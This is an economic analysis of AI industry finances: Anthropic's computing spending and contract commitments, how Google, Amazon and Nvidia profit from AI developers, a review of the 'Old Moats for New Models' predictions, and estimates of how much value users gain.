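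### Where Anthropic's money goes

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The third-quarter spending equaled about 59% of its revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter, partly because of expensive short-term contracts.

Cloud companies receive most of this money first. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing. Nvidia then gets a share when those companies buy its chips.

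Anthropic's future commitments are much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts them at $900.9 billion, slightly more than in the company's previous filing.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
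| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The yearly average for 2027 to 2030 is almost three times the rate at which Anthropic was spending in the third quarter, about $40 billion a year. Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less. If it commits to $10 billion and needs only $7 billion, each unit it uses costs 43% more than planned.

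Amazon and Google appear to be the largest recipients of Anthropic's spending on computing. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in April to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*, a news digest, repeats a report from an unnamed source that Anthropic plans to spend about $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips over five years. If both figures are right and Anthropic's total includes both contracts, the two companies will receive about a third of it. Anthropic also agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

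OpenAI is in a similar position but has less revenue to pay for computing. Greg Brockman testified in court that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $22 billion.

Companies this young could not normally afford such sums. Yet Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth.

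### How Google and Amazon profit from a rival

Google competes with Anthropic for business customers, but it also gains from many of Anthropic's sales. For every $100 customers spent on Claude in the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $59 on computing and infrastructure and lost about $3. If all $59 had gone to Google Cloud, Google would have made an operating profit of about $21 at the division's average margin.

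Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic. At the company's November value of about $1.2 trillion, a 1% stake was worth about $12 billion. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments, compared with AWS's operating income of $11.4 billion. Most such gains are changes in the estimated value of shares and bring in no cash until the owner sells.

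They can also be a poor guide to how the developer is doing. Microsoft recorded a net gain of $207 million on its OpenAI investments in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion. A year earlier, Microsoft had recorded a loss of $3.1 billion on them.

Critics call these deals circular because a supplier invests in a developer that then spends the money on the supplier's services. Amazon's deal with Anthropic is partly circular. Amazon invested $5 billion when it signed the deal in April and may invest up to $20 billion more. But even the full $25 billion would cover only a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to spend, so most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

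Amazon can profit even if a rival overtakes Anthropic, because its Bedrock service also sells access to models from OpenAI, Moonshot and SpaceX's AI business. The number of tokens Bedrock processed grew almost 17-fold in a year. Google similarly earns money whether a customer chooses Gemini or Claude running on Google's chips.

This protects both companies if one developer overtakes another, but not if overall demand for AI falls. Anthropic's reported $200 billion plan would be about a third of Alphabet's $567.7 billion of contracted future revenue. Rijo reports that Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, so it may have to pay if their tenants cannot. In a slump, Google could lose a large customer and much of the value of its shares in that customer while having to honour those guarantees.

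### *Old Moats for New Models*

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj used Teece's theory to predict how competition between AI models would develop. They wrote when GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were among the best models, and more than two years of relevant evidence has accumulated since.

Azoulay and colleagues expected patents to give AI developers little protection. They compared AI patents to lottery tickets, which may be worth buying even though most win nothing. They expected secrecy and tacit knowledge to work better, but not for long, because engineers change jobs and models leak. They were right about both. Google has not used its transformer patents against rivals, and open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026.

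They expected six complementary assets to protect the established companies much more. The evidence for some is far better than for others.

| Asset | Why it should protect established companies | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training | Few companies can afford the chips, networks and software | Strong protection |
| Capacity to serve users | Running a popular model can cost more than training it, and a browser can favour its owner's model | Strong protection |
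| Safety and governance | Experienced companies can satisfy regulators and reassure customers more easily | Unclear |
| Benchmarks | Companies invest in the tests that measure progress | Little protection, since outsiders run many important tests |
| Training data | Private or licensed data is expensive | Some protection, though DeepSeek relied mainly on web pages and e-books |
| Feedback from users | More users provide more data, which improves the model | Little protection so far |

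Computing is the clearest case. Azoulay and colleagues showed how high the barrier was by citing Meta's plan to own 350,000 Nvidia H100s, worth about $10 billion, by the end of 2024. Anthropic now spends that much on computing every three months. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

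The forecast that newcomers would only build applications, as developers do for Apple's and Google's phones, has been less accurate. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all trained competitive models, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue using rented hardware.

The newcomers needed rich backers or suppliers willing to rent them computing power. xAI had Elon Musk's money and has since become part of SpaceX, and DeepSeek had a hedge fund's chips. Several cloud companies wanted Anthropic's business, and any that refused to rent to it would have lost that business to a competitor. Because several companies owned the scarce computing power, a newcomer could get access to it, but had to pay them much of what it earned.

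The paper also focused on competition between model companies, so it gave less attention to how much of the profit their suppliers would keep. Azoulay and colleagues did acknowledge that the most important assets might not be visible yet, and that companies not yet founded might control them.

The paper suggested that Meta, a "rogue" giant, might keep powerful models open, and Meta did so for about two years. By the end of 2023, according to the paper's calculations, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or two of its descendants. The paper's doubts about Meta's commitment proved justified. Models have stayed open mainly because several Chinese companies took over Meta's role, which the paper did not foresee.

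Nvidia may now have the best reason to support open models. Anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it, so open models increase demand for Nvidia's main product without competing with it. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

### What users gain

Profits don't measure the gains to the people who use a technology, who usually benefit most from an innovation. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products.

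Nordhaus reached this figure by estimating that innovators keep about 7% of the benefit at first, and that their extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year as rivals imitate them. Suppose an innovation brings the same benefit every year for ever, and future benefits are worth 9% less for each year of waiting. The innovator's share of the total is then roughly

7% × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) = 2.2%

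AI suppliers are probably keeping more than 2.2% of the value they create now. If Nvidia's quarterly operating profit were 2.2% of the value its chips created, that value would be $3.5 trillion, or roughly a tenth of the world's quarterly economic output. Users are unlikely to be gaining that much already, although the chips will remain useful for years. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over an innovation's whole life, and innovators keep the largest share at the beginning.

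AI prices are falling fast enough for users' share to grow. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it drops by more than half in four months, about the time open-weight models take to catch up. The cost of answering a question on a test of PhD-level science with 75% accuracy fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

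Customers who always buy the newest model save less than this, because the estimate measures the cost of a fixed level of ability. Many customers have also responded to lower prices by using AI more, so developers' revenue and Nvidia's sales have grown while the price of each answer has fallen.

Many consumers pay nothing. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and that by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That is about 90 cents a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion monthly users. Anyone who saves an hour a year with the free version almost certainly gains more than OpenAI earns from showing them ads.

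Companies that build products on other companies' AI models may gain less. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a developer that sells its AI to two competing firms, which adapt it and sell the results to consumers. As computing gets cheaper, consumers and the developer both gain, but the two firms may earn less. This result is theoretical, but it fits Teece's argument that neither firm has anything scarce to sell when both can buy the same AI and improve it cheaply.
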